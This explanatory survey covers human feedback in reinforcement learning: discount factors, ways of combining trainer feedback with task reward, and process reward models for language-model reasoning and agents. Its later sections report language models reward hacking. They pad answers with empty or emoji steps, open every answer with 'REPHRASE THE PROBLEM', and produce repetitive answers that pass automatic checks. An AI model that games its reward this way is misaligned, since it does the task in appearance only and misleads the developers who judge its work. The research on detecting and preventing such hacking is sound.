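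The only trainer in that study was one of the researchers, and at least 61% of the feedback was negative in every condition. In the runs without a demonstration, 75% to 82% was negative, even at γ = 0. Evidently a knowledgeable trainer can drop the habit of giving more praise than criticism, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with ordinary users. The remedy also requires someone who can perform the task, which evaluative feedback alone does not.

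### Choosing a discount factor

Knox and Stone conclude that if a person might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They recommend myopic learning for practical applications because local bias is probably unavoidable there. They expect the greatest future gains to come from learners that look ahead, but they leave building one for complex tasks to later research.

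Knox and colleagues advise against subtracting the highest score in each state from all the scores there. When they tried this correction on scores learned from comparisons in 90 small grid worlds, the learner that added up the scores behaved exactly like the one that took the highest immediate score. The correction therefore stops the learner from looping, but it also removes the benefit of looking ahead.

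Another approach would be to copy the discounting that people use when they judge behaviour. In their 2022 work on preferences, Knox and colleagues suspect that learning would benefit if the program's γ matched the person's, but they call this guidance speculative and note that the question has not yet been studied rigorously. People also may not have a single γ to match. In hyperbolic discounting, a popular account of how people discount, a reward loses value quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. If its weight after t steps is 1/(1 + t), for instance, the first step of delay halves it and the eleventh reduces it by only 8%, whereas a fixed γ would reduce it by the same percentage at every step.

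Human feedback may not show how far ahead a learner should add it up. Knox and colleagues point out that if people compare single actions and the designer assumes they are comparing immediate rewards, the fitted reward function is the same for every value of the discount factor γ. Chatbot developers who compare single replies therefore can't use their data to decide how much weight to give the rest of the conversation, although under that assumption the weight can change which reply is best.

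## How much learning human feedback saves when a task reward also exists

When a task has its own reward to define the goal, human feedback only has to lead the agent to good behaviour sooner, and the designer can phase it out once the agent has enough experience. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two signals as complementary. A person can tell good actions from bad ones almost immediately, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. A task reward may carry almost no information before the end, as in chess, but it can't be wrong about the goal because it defines it.

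Earlier results had suggested that human feedback and task reward could each make up for the other's weakness. TAMER agents learned quickly and then stopped improving, while many agents that learned from the task reward started slowly and overtook them. An agent that learns from both might start fast and still finish well, but its performance depends on where the feedback enters the learning algorithm.

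### Four ways to combine the signals

Each method starts after a trainer has taught a TAMER agent. That session leaves behind Ĥ(s, a), a fixed prediction of how the trainer would judge action a in state s. A new agent then learns Q from the task reward with Sarsa(λ), and the program uses Ĥ to help it, with a weight β. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, name the four most successful methods:

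| Method | Rule | What Ĥ affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward, and through it the value estimates |
| Q-augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), wherever the learner uses Q | The value updates and the choice of action |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The choice of action only |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), choose the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a); otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action only |

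β stays constant in Q-augmentation but shrinks after every episode in the other three methods. In the 2010 experiments, it shrank by 2% per episode, leaving 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500.

Action biasing and control sharing behave differently when the agent and the trainer disagree. Suppose the agent's own estimates favour going right by 0.5, while the trainer's model favours going left by 1. Action biasing goes left as long as β is above 0.5, and goes right once β falls below that. Control sharing at β = 0.3 goes left at least 30% of the time, however strongly the agent's experience favours going right.

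### Results on two tasks

In their 2010 study, Knox and Stone tested eight methods on mountain car. They used two trainers' models from their earlier study, one that performed near the middle of the 19 and one that performed best. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run.

Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both models, and control sharing came second. Reward shaping and Q-augmentation also beat Sarsa(λ) alone. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the run than an agent that followed the model alone. Methods that changed the learner's set-up at the start, such as by giving it Ĥ as an extra input, did worse.

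The benefit lasted beyond the early episodes. When Knox and Stone trained Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, the better version took about 99 steps to reach the hilltop. Almost all the combined learners that had beaten Sarsa(λ) after 500 episodes also beat this result, so one session of human feedback helped them at least as much as 500 more episodes of practice.

The 2012 study added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. Knox and Stone counted a method as fully successful if it beat both Sarsa(λ) and the trainer's model, over the whole run and at its end.

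| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Q-augmentation | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and the trainer's models at the end | Full success, but significantly worse than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Beat Sarsa(λ) on both measures, and the trainer's models at the end | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) |

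These results use the best value of β for each method, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared how the methods performed at their worst settings, how wide a range of settings helped, and whether the same settings worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best.

So far, the evidence covers only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the model for cart pole.

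### Why it helps to leave the value estimates alone

Knox and Stone found that the four methods performed better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they affected the updates to Q. Q-augmentation, which does both, came in the middle. The weakness of reward shaping surprised them at first, because other researchers had suggested it more often than any alternative. But designers add shaping rewards mainly to guide exploration, and changing the reward does this only indirectly.

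Najar and Chetouani attribute the pattern to a difference between Q and human approval. Because of discounting, Q also depends on how close the agent is to the goal, whereas approval depends only on how the chosen action compares with the others available at that moment. In the row of six cells, the correct Q for going right rises from 0.656 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 5, but a person who approves each of these moves gives +1 every time.

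Suppose the person has approved only the move right from cell 3, β and the learning rate are both 1, and the agent's own estimates are all 0. Under Q-augmentation, the approved move starts with a value of 1. When the agent makes the move, it gets no reward and reaches cell 4, where the best estimate is still 0, so the update lowers the move's value from 1 to 0. The update corrects the approval as if it were a forecast of reward, so the approval is lost after one use even though the move was correct. Under action biasing, the agent's own estimate stays at 0, but the program adds the +1 again whenever the agent returns to cell 3, until β has faded.

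This also explains why β can stay constant in Q-augmentation. In a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, the method is equivalent to ordinary learning with βĤ added to the starting estimates, which experience then corrects like any others.

Reward shaping causes the opposite problem, because the agent receives the +1 as real reward each time and never learns to disregard it. In the same example, going back and forth between cells 3 and 4 earns more than finishing whenever β is above 0.19. Fading β should eventually solve this, but if β falls only at the end of an episode, it won't fall while the agent keeps looping.

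The 2010 study included a potential-based method, which can't change the best policy. Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest judgement that Ĥ predicted for any action in that state, and this affected learning less than any other method. They suggest that the trainers' feedback contained information about which action to take in a state, but little about how good the state was. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about how good states are.

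The agent's starting estimates can also interfere with the trainer's feedback. Every step in mountain car gives a reward of −1, so if all estimates start at 0, any action the agent tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried. Steering the agent toward good actions therefore lowers their estimates and makes the bad ones look better by comparison. Sarsa(λ) alone did best with estimates starting at 0, but nearly all the combined methods did better with estimates starting at about −120. A designer who adds human feedback to a well-tuned learner may therefore have to tune it again.

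### Rare and mistaken feedback

A complete training session produces a fairly reliable model, but feedback from a teacher who is often silent or wrong does not. Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with this kind of teacher, and Najar and Chetouani report that Advise outperformed action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping.

A likely reason is that the influence of a label in Advise depends on how reliable the labels are and how many agree. A fading β instead shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much evidence there is for each state. At β = 0.5, control sharing uses the trainer's model for half the decisions in a state, even if the model's prediction there is based on one mistaken key press.

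With action biasing, the agent can recover from a mistake only once β is small enough. Suppose the trainer's model wrongly gives +1 to moving left from cell 3, and the agent has already learned the correct values of 0.81 for right and 0.656 for left. The agent still goes left until β drops below 0.154, the difference between those values. If two actions are almost equally good, a mistaken preference lasts much longer, but the agent loses less reward by following it.

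Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that methods acting on the agent's choices are better only when the person makes few errors and has enough influence on learning. Their algorithm therefore doesn't commit to one method. It gives each of the four methods a score, picks one at random with a preference for high scores, and uses it for a whole episode. It then compares the task reward R from that episode with each method's score w:

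w ← w + τ × (share of similarity) × (R − w)

Here τ is a learning rate, and the share of similarity measures how likely that method was, relative to the others, to have chosen the same actions. One episode updates the scores of several methods. Because R comes only from the task, feedback that pleases the teacher but hurts performance lowers the scores of the methods that rely on it. Yu and colleagues report that the algorithm worked well compared with using any one method throughout, with simulated and real people, in Pac-Man and cart pole.

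Their simulated teacher gave more information than an approval key would. It assigned a positive number to the best action and a negative number to every other action, so the agent learned which action was best even when it had just taken a different one.

### A shorter horizon and the bias it brings

In principle, good guidance saves learning by reducing how far ahead the agent has to look. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a guess h(s) of each state's optimal value. The agent collects experience in the original task but learns from a modified version, with

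reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor = λγ

The mixing coefficient λ ranges from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the λ of eligibility traces. At λ = 1, h has no effect and the agent solves the original task. At λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that.

A discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Setting λ to 0.9 lowers the discount factor to 0.891 and the horizon to about 9 steps. Cheng and colleagues note that the amount of experience an algorithm needs grows with at least the square of the horizon. The shorter problem could therefore need about a hundredth of the experience, though the saving would be smaller if the designer later returns λ to 1.

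In the row of six cells, if h equals each cell's optimal value, the agent acts perfectly at λ = 0, as a myopic learner does when the shaping potential is the optimal value.

Potential-based shaping can use the same guess h and does not change which policy is best, whatever h is. But it leaves the discount factor unchanged, so the algorithm may still explore as if it had to work out every long-term consequence itself. Cheng and colleagues explicitly shorten the horizon, but a wrong h can then bias the agent.

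Suppose h is correct everywhere except in cell 2, where it is 1 instead of 0.729. At λ = 0, going left from cell 3 scores 0.9 and going right scores 0.81, so the agent never gets past cell 3. Once λ is above about 0.37, the agent gives the real reward enough weight to finish again.

Even a uniform error can do harm in a task that ends. If h is 0.3 too high in every cell except the last, stepping back from cell 5 scores 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 at λ = 0, while finishing scores only 1. A surplus of praise causes the same problem for learners that add up human feedback.

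Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ during training, so that the agent relies on h early and on its own experience later. They show the effect of a poor guess on a chain of ten states in which the best policy always moves right. With λ at 0.5 and h at zero everywhere, the agent became short-sighted. When h was set to the values of that short-sighted policy, the agent still didn't learn to move right in every state. It did learn this when h was set to the values of a random policy, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones, which mattered more than their size.

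Cheng and colleagues also sped up several leading algorithms in simulated robot control and computer-generated games. Their guesses of state values can come from an engineer's knowledge, expert recordings or data from earlier policies. Human approval and disapproval, however, mostly compare actions within a state, as the weak results for potential-based shaping suggested. The theory therefore explains how foresight can reduce the experience an agent needs, but not how much a person giving feedback with two keys would reduce it.

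In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) add shaped rewards designed by an engineer to an algorithm that explores by seeking novelty. They prove that certain kinds of shaping reduce the experience the algorithm needs without lowering its eventual performance, and their experiments agree with the proof. The result supports the general claim that hints can replace exploration, but it covers only suitable hints, and a person's feedback may not qualify.

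### The cost in human time

A count of episodes saved doesn't include the trainer's time. If a person gives feedback before the agent starts learning from the task reward, a designer can reuse the model learned from that feedback in hundreds of runs, so each run takes very little of the trainer's time. But every run needs its own training session if the person gives feedback while the agent is also learning from the task reward.

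Knox and Stone tested the second arrangement with action biasing and control sharing. Training sessions took about 8 minutes for mountain car and 15 for cart pole. The trainer, one of the researchers, completed 12 runs on each task, which took about four and a half hours in total. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, but both methods beat Sarsa(λ) in every condition, collecting almost twice as much reward even in the weakest case.

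A trainer who can step in at any time needs influence where they have just been teaching, but not elsewhere. Knox and Stone therefore replaced the fixed timetable for β with a record of recent training:

β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries of f)

The list f describes the agent's current situation, and the list e records how recently the trainer was active in similar situations, with every entry between 0 and 1. The constant c sets the maximum influence, and was 2 in mountain car with control sharing. If the overlap with recent training is 0.9, β is 1.8 and the trainer's model makes every decision. At an overlap of 0.05, β is 0.1 and the model makes one decision in ten. The entries of e fade when the trainer is inactive, so control eventually returns to the agent.

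Human training from the first episode produced more reward over the whole run than training that began after 20 or 25 episodes. But when Knox and Stone compared equally long stretches from the moment training began, agents that had already practiced alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. A person can therefore wait to see whether the agent needs help.

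Larger tasks soon take more time than people are willing to give. Yu and colleagues planned for people to give input on only 1% of steps, but a run with a person still took an hour and a half on average on a five-by-five Pac-Man board with two pieces of food and one ghost. A run on a medium-sized board would have taken 11.3 times as long, or about 17 hours, so they didn't try it with people.

Whether such sessions are worthwhile depends on the consequences of the agent's mistakes. A simulated car can fail a thousand times with little consequence, so even eight minutes of a person's time may not be worth spending. On a physical robot, each failure can take time or break something. Knox and Stone expected feedback to help most in tasks that need a lot of exploration before any informative reward, tasks where the learner can get stuck on a mediocre solution, and tasks where the reward is noisy.

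### Taking the controls instead of judging

Some of the savings that researchers attribute to human input come from people who do more than judge the agent's actions. A person watching a robot reach for the wrong object can press a disapproval key, tell it which object to pick up, or take the controls and move the arm. Najar and Chetouani rank such inputs by how much control they give the person. Evaluative feedback is near the low end, where the agent learns mostly by itself, and demonstrations are at the high end.

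A takeover shows the agent the correct action without a series of disapprovals first. It also moves the robot past the difficult point, so the agent can practise what comes next. Control sharing has a similar effect, except that the trainer's model chooses the action, and the agent updates its values as if it had made the choice itself.

Takeovers, however, require a person who can perform the task and pay continuous attention. If a robot learns quickly from a mixture of takeovers and approvals, its speed is weak evidence of how it would do with approvals alone. A fair comparison would include the time people spent on each kind of input as well as the robot's final performance.

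Najar and Chetouani describe a 2018 framework by Nicholas Waytowich and colleagues in which a person first gives demonstrations, then guidance, and then evaluative feedback. Demonstration, the most demanding work for the person, comes early, when the agent has learned the least. The framework uses measures such as the agent's performance to decide when to switch.

Instructions can also reduce the person's work. Najar and colleagues built a system that works out what a person's gestures mean, as Najar's 2016 robot did. Unlike that robot, it can learn from a task reward as well as from evaluative feedback. In simulated sorting and maze tasks, and on a real robot, the instructions sped up learning and reduced the number of signals the person had to give.

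## Whether scoring each step helps language models learn to reason and act

When developers train a language model on millions of solutions, people can judge only a tiny share of the steps. To score the rest, developers can train a process reward model on the labelled steps, much as TAMER learned to predict its trainer's feedback. The usual alternative is an outcome reward for the final answer.

Developers can have the model write many answers and pick the one with the best step scores, or they can use the scores as rewards to train the model. Most of the early evidence for process reward models is about picking answers, and it doesn't easily apply to training.

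### Word problems with human step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared both kinds of supervision on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. For example, one model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still gave the correct answer.

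To train the step scorer, people read each solution and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

Before using any scorer, the researchers compared a model that imitated human-written solutions with one that saw five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. Their trace error rates differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%, although the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

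The researchers then used the step scorer for training, treating each step as a separate task. At each step, the model proposed 96 next steps, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there. The model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. A step got no credit for the scores of later steps, so the learner was myopic and the scores worked as value shaping.

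| Training after imitating human solutions | Final-answer error, one answer per problem | Final-answer error, choosing among 96 answers with a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Rewarding correct final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Using a learned outcome scorer | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Using the step scorer | 34.4% | 12.9% |

With one answer per problem, the step scorer was barely better than checking final answers, and the outcome scorer did better than both. The four models were within two points of each other when there were 96 answers to choose from.

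Uesato and colleagues stress the trace errors instead. The model trained with step scores had a trace error of 3.8%, compared with 12.4% for the model that learned from final answers without imitating human solutions. But a model that imitated human solutions first and then learned from final answers had one of 3.7%. Both models trained on final answers also had a learned scorer to choose among their answers. Human reasoning clearly helped, but it may have helped more through the written solutions than through the step labels.

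The outcome scorer was trained only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the scorer than working out the answer itself.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. A model writes out its thoughts about the steps of a solution, then predicts whether the outcome is correct, and is rewarded only for the prediction. Thoughts that identify a faulty step tend to lead to better predictions, so training makes such thoughts more common without anyone labelling the steps. The method depends on faulty steps affecting the outcome, which is more often true in mathematics than elsewhere.

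### 800,000 labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more human labels and harder problems, from mathematics competitions. People working for OpenAI labelled each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral. After filtering, the dataset, PRM800K, contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, because each contained a mistake the scorer had missed. In a later simulation, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

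The program ranked each finished answer by multiplying the scorer's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing from up to 1,860 answers per problem, the step scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat both an outcome scorer and a majority vote, and its lead grew as the number of answers increased. On newer exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with 100 answers each, the step scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

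The two large scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained small scorers on identical solutions, giving some scorers step labels and others outcome labels. The scorers trained on step labels still performed clearly better.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so the scorer learns little from being told only that an attempt failed, while a step label shows where the mistake is. They also think their results agree with those of Uesato and colleagues, because in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

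All of these results come from ranking. The researchers deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the answers.

### Why a good judge can be a poor reward

When a scorer only ranks finished answers, the model that wrote them doesn't change, so the answers are mostly of the kind the scorer was trained to judge. When the scores are used to train the model, the model changes in whatever way raises its score. If the scorer overrates some unusual kind of step, the model will eventually produce that step and learn to repeat it.

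The arithmetic also differs. Ranking usually multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest, while standard reinforcement learning adds them. If a model pads a sound five-step solution with twenty harmless steps, and every step scores 0.95, the sum rises from 4.75 to 23.75, while the product falls from about 0.77 to 0.28 and the lowest score stays the same.

| Answer | Product of the scores | Lowest score | Sum of the scores |
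|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.77 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Five steps and twenty harmless ones | 0.28 | 0.95 | 23.75 |

Ranking answers by the product of their step scores favors the shorter answer, while ranking by the lowest step score favors neither. A model trained on the sum of the scores will learn to pad its answers with extra steps.

The human labels in PRM800K offered some protection against padding, because they distinguished positive steps, which moved toward the solution, from neutral steps, which were merely correct and reasonable. During early data collection, people built solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps. But the scorer ranked answers best when the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, which removes the distinction a training reward would need to discourage padding.

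### Sampling instead of labelling

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from that step, and a program checks the final answers. People still have to supply the problems and their correct answers.

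Suppose 5 of 8 continuations succeed when started just before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed when started just after it. The estimated value falls from 0.625 to 0.25, so the step's advantage is −0.375. Value shaping relies on a person to foresee such harm, whereas here the program measures it by running the continuations. The measurement is rough because, with only eight continuations at each point, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 0.23. It also depends on which model generates the continuations, since a stronger one might recover from the same step more often.

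Wang and colleagues turned the continuations into soft and hard labels. The soft label is the share that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise. In this example, the hard label is 1 both before and after the harmful step. More sampling can make hard labels worse. If a mistake leaves a 10% chance of success, the hard label will be 1 in 34% of cases with four continuations and in 57% with eight. When the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. They still trained their scorer on hard labels, because these were simpler to use and worked about as well as soft ones.

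The study tested both uses of the scorer. For ranking, each model wrote 256 answers per problem. On a set of 500 competition problems, the step scorer selected a correct answer to 44.5% when one large model wrote the answers, compared with 40.4% for an outcome scorer. With another large model, the figures were 47.0% and 45.3%.

For training, the researchers used PPO with a reward at the end of each step, and measured accuracy on one answer per problem:

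| Model and problems | Before reinforcement learning | With an outcome scorer | With the step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, school word problems | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, competition problems | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, school word problems | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, competition problems | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The step scorer did better every time, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the comparison omits the simplest alternative, rewarding the model directly for correct final answers instead of using a scorer's guess.

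Before reinforcement learning, the step scorer was better than a majority vote at choosing among Mistral-7B's answers to competition problems. The scorer's choices were correct on 37.3% of problems, and the vote's on 35.1%. After reinforcement learning, the scorer did worse than the vote, with 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the original scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model, and suggest repeating the process.

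### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should be the change it makes to the chance of success, called its advantage, rather than the chance itself. Suppose one step lowers a partial answer's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.75, while another raises a different partial answer's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. A program that keeps the partial answer with the higher chance of success will keep the harmful step and drop the helpful one. Scoring by advantage ranks the helpful step higher, at +0.20 compared with −0.05.

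In training, they weight the update for each step by

Q(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a)

The first term comes from the final outcome. The second is the step's advantage, estimated from continuations written by another policy, called the prover. α sets how much the advantage counts.

Like value shaping with a person's judgement, this rule uses each step's score without adding the scores of later steps. Adding them would remove the benefit. Each score is the change in the prover's chance of success, which ends at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the scores from a given step onward add up to the outcome minus the prover's chance before that step. That earlier chance is the same whichever step the model takes, so subtracting it has no effect on average, and the model would learn only what the outcome already teaches.

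If the prover is the model itself, the same thing happens without any adding up, because a standard policy-gradient algorithm already estimates the model's own advantages from outcomes. Better estimates can still reduce the noise, which may be why VinePPO benefited from continuations written by the model it was training. But if the model almost always fails, its chance of success stays near zero whatever it does, so its own advantages provide little information.

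A prover that almost always succeeds is no better, because it can recover from nearly any step. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for provers of moderate strength. One way to make such a prover is to let the original model answer K times and count a success if any answer is right. If the model succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose the model's chance of success is 0.3 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one.

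| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance after the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When the researchers searched for good answers, K = 4 worked best for most models. A weaker prover could help a stronger model. When they trained models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, although both models soon outperformed it. Deep TAMER agents likewise learned to play better than the people who trained them.

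Models trained with these step scores were over 7% more accurate than models trained with an outcome scorer, and learned about six times as efficiently. As with *Math-Shepherd*, the labels came from sampling continuations and checking their answers, not from people judging steps.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. In several training runs, the model then learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step contributed nothing, but it scored highly because a capable prover can still solve a restated problem. In theory the two rewards lead to the same update, because they differ by the same amount for every possible next step. In practice a model samples only a few steps at a time, and the easy reward made rephrasing a habit before the model found a better step.

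### What summed step scores teach

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest arrangement, which adds the sum of a model's step scores to its reward for a correct answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using a scorer built by the *Math-Shepherd* method. The model ended up less accurate than one rewarded only for correct answers.

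The model's answers grew longer during training and filled up with tiny steps. Asked for a term in a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, followed by steps of a single word or emoji. The later steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but the total return reached 146.42. The empty steps formed a positive circuit in text, since the model could always earn more reward by adding another. The scorer's total also rose when the researchers inserted repeated or meaningless steps into correct solutions.

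Wang and colleagues had summed step rewards without reporting any such failure. This may be because they limited sequences to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

Human labels don't prevent the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of human-labeled solution steps, and found that summing its scores made training collapse almost immediately. In one example, the model planned for three steps and then made mistakes in the solution. The scorer gave the planning steps high scores and the faulty steps negative ones, so the update pushed the model toward planning without solving the problem.

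### Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, clipping, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, steps that score 0.98 and 0.93 both earn 0, and an emoji that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. No step can earn a positive reward, so the model can't increase its total by adding unnecessary steps. It can still reduce its total penalty by writing fewer steps, which is safe only because it also has to get the answer right.

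The second remedy rewards the model with the difference between the scores of adjacent steps and gives the last step no step score. Most of the scores cancel when these differences are summed, so the total can't keep growing as the answer gets longer. Potential-based shaping prevents loops in the same way. Both remedies stabilised the training of models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and every model in the study improved with a suitable reward.

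Cheng and colleagues noticed that programs often rank answers by their lowest-scoring step, and they used the same rule to calculate returns in training. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

| Step | Score | Return from adding up later scores (γ = 1) | Return from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
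| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

If the return is the sum of the step scores, even the mistake has a positive return because a good step follows it. If the return is the minimum score, one mistake lowers the return of every step before it, and extra steps can't make up for it. This penalizes the first two steps although they were sound, which also happens when a model learns from a wrong final answer.

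With the minimum, training on human-derived step scores alone did about as well as training on checked answers and took about 30% as many training steps, so the step scores mostly sped up training. The best result came from adding a 10% share of checked answers to the step scores. That model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 53.3% on five sets of mathematics problems.

Using the minimum didn't end reward hacking either. Cheng and colleagues also saw models learn to write answers with a single step or none. Some long, repetitive answers passed the automatic outcome checks, and training on them made a model collapse within five updates.

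Later work treats these failures as a general risk of learned scorers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common forms of reward hacking, including meaningless repetition, too few steps, reasoning that doesn't solve the problem, and correct answers reached through wrong logic. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scores as the main reward, because a model can exploit consistent flaws in the scorer. DeepSeek abandoned step scores partly for this reason.

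### Credit for single tokens from judgements of whole answers

Most human feedback on language models compares whole answers, and two methods from 2024 divide it among tokens without asking people for more. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to a frozen copy of the original model. After training, each token has an implicit score:

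β × log [ probability in the trained model / probability in the original model ]

At β = 0.1, a token scores −0.21 if training lowers its probability from 0.4 to 0.05, and +0.07 if training doubles its probability. Rafailov and colleagues showed that in a perfectly trained model, this score equals any reward for the token itself plus the change in value that the token causes. So when only the whole answer earns a reward, the scores measure each token's progress, in Setlur and colleagues' sense of the word.

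Alex Chan and colleagues used the reward model that developers ordinarily train on human comparisons. Such a model assigns attention weights to an answer's tokens as it scores the answer, and their method divides the score among the tokens in proportion to those weights. If the score is 2 and a name in the answer receives 30% of the attention, the name earns 0.6. They showed that this is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. In their tests, it also made training faster and more stable.

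In both methods, people judge the answer and a program infers which words earned that judgment. A rater may have preferred an answer for one correct date, but if the preferred answers in the data are also more polite, polite words will get some of the credit. A token can also receive high attention without having caused the score. Dividing the credit poorly can still slow learning.

### Agents that act over many turns

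An agent's steps are harder to judge than the steps of a calculation, because a wrong one can still be useful. An agent repairing a program, for example, may open the wrong file and learn from it that the fault lies elsewhere. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action often has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. It proposes having a program check each step against fixed rules about what kind of input and output the step may have. This requires no labeling, and a model can't raise its score with persuasive wording. However, the check can't establish whether a well-formed step was a good idea.

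Zhang, whose 2026 survey now covers work up to the end of July, describes credit assignment for agents as working out which turn mattered and then which tokens within that turn. The survey includes 56 methods that assign credit directly, and more of them concern agents than reasoning alone.

Many methods score whole turns. Suppose an agent booking a train has a 0.5 chance of success. It searches the timetable, which leaves the chance at 0.5, then enters the wrong date, which lowers it to 0.1. It notices the error and corrects it, which brings the chance back to 0.5, and then completes the booking.

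| Turn | Chance of success afterwards | Credit for the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Search the timetable | 0.5 | 0 |
| Enter the wrong date | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Correct the date | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Complete the booking | 1 | +0.5 |

Group-relative training would give all four turns the same credit. Turn-level credit scores the mistake and its repair separately, and the two scores cancel, so the agent can't gain reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

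The chances in the table are hard to measure because a program often can't restart an agent from an earlier turn. Zhang proves that without such restarts or strong assumptions about the data, a log of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

For example, a website comes in two equally common versions, and the agent sees a hint about which version it has, but the log doesn't record the hint. The agent uses tool A on the first version and tool B on the second, and always succeeds. If B works on both versions and A only on the first, B's average success rate is 0.5 higher than A's. If A works on both and B only on the second, B's is 0.5 lower. The log is identical in both cases, so a scorer can't determine from it which tool deserves more credit, however much data it contains.

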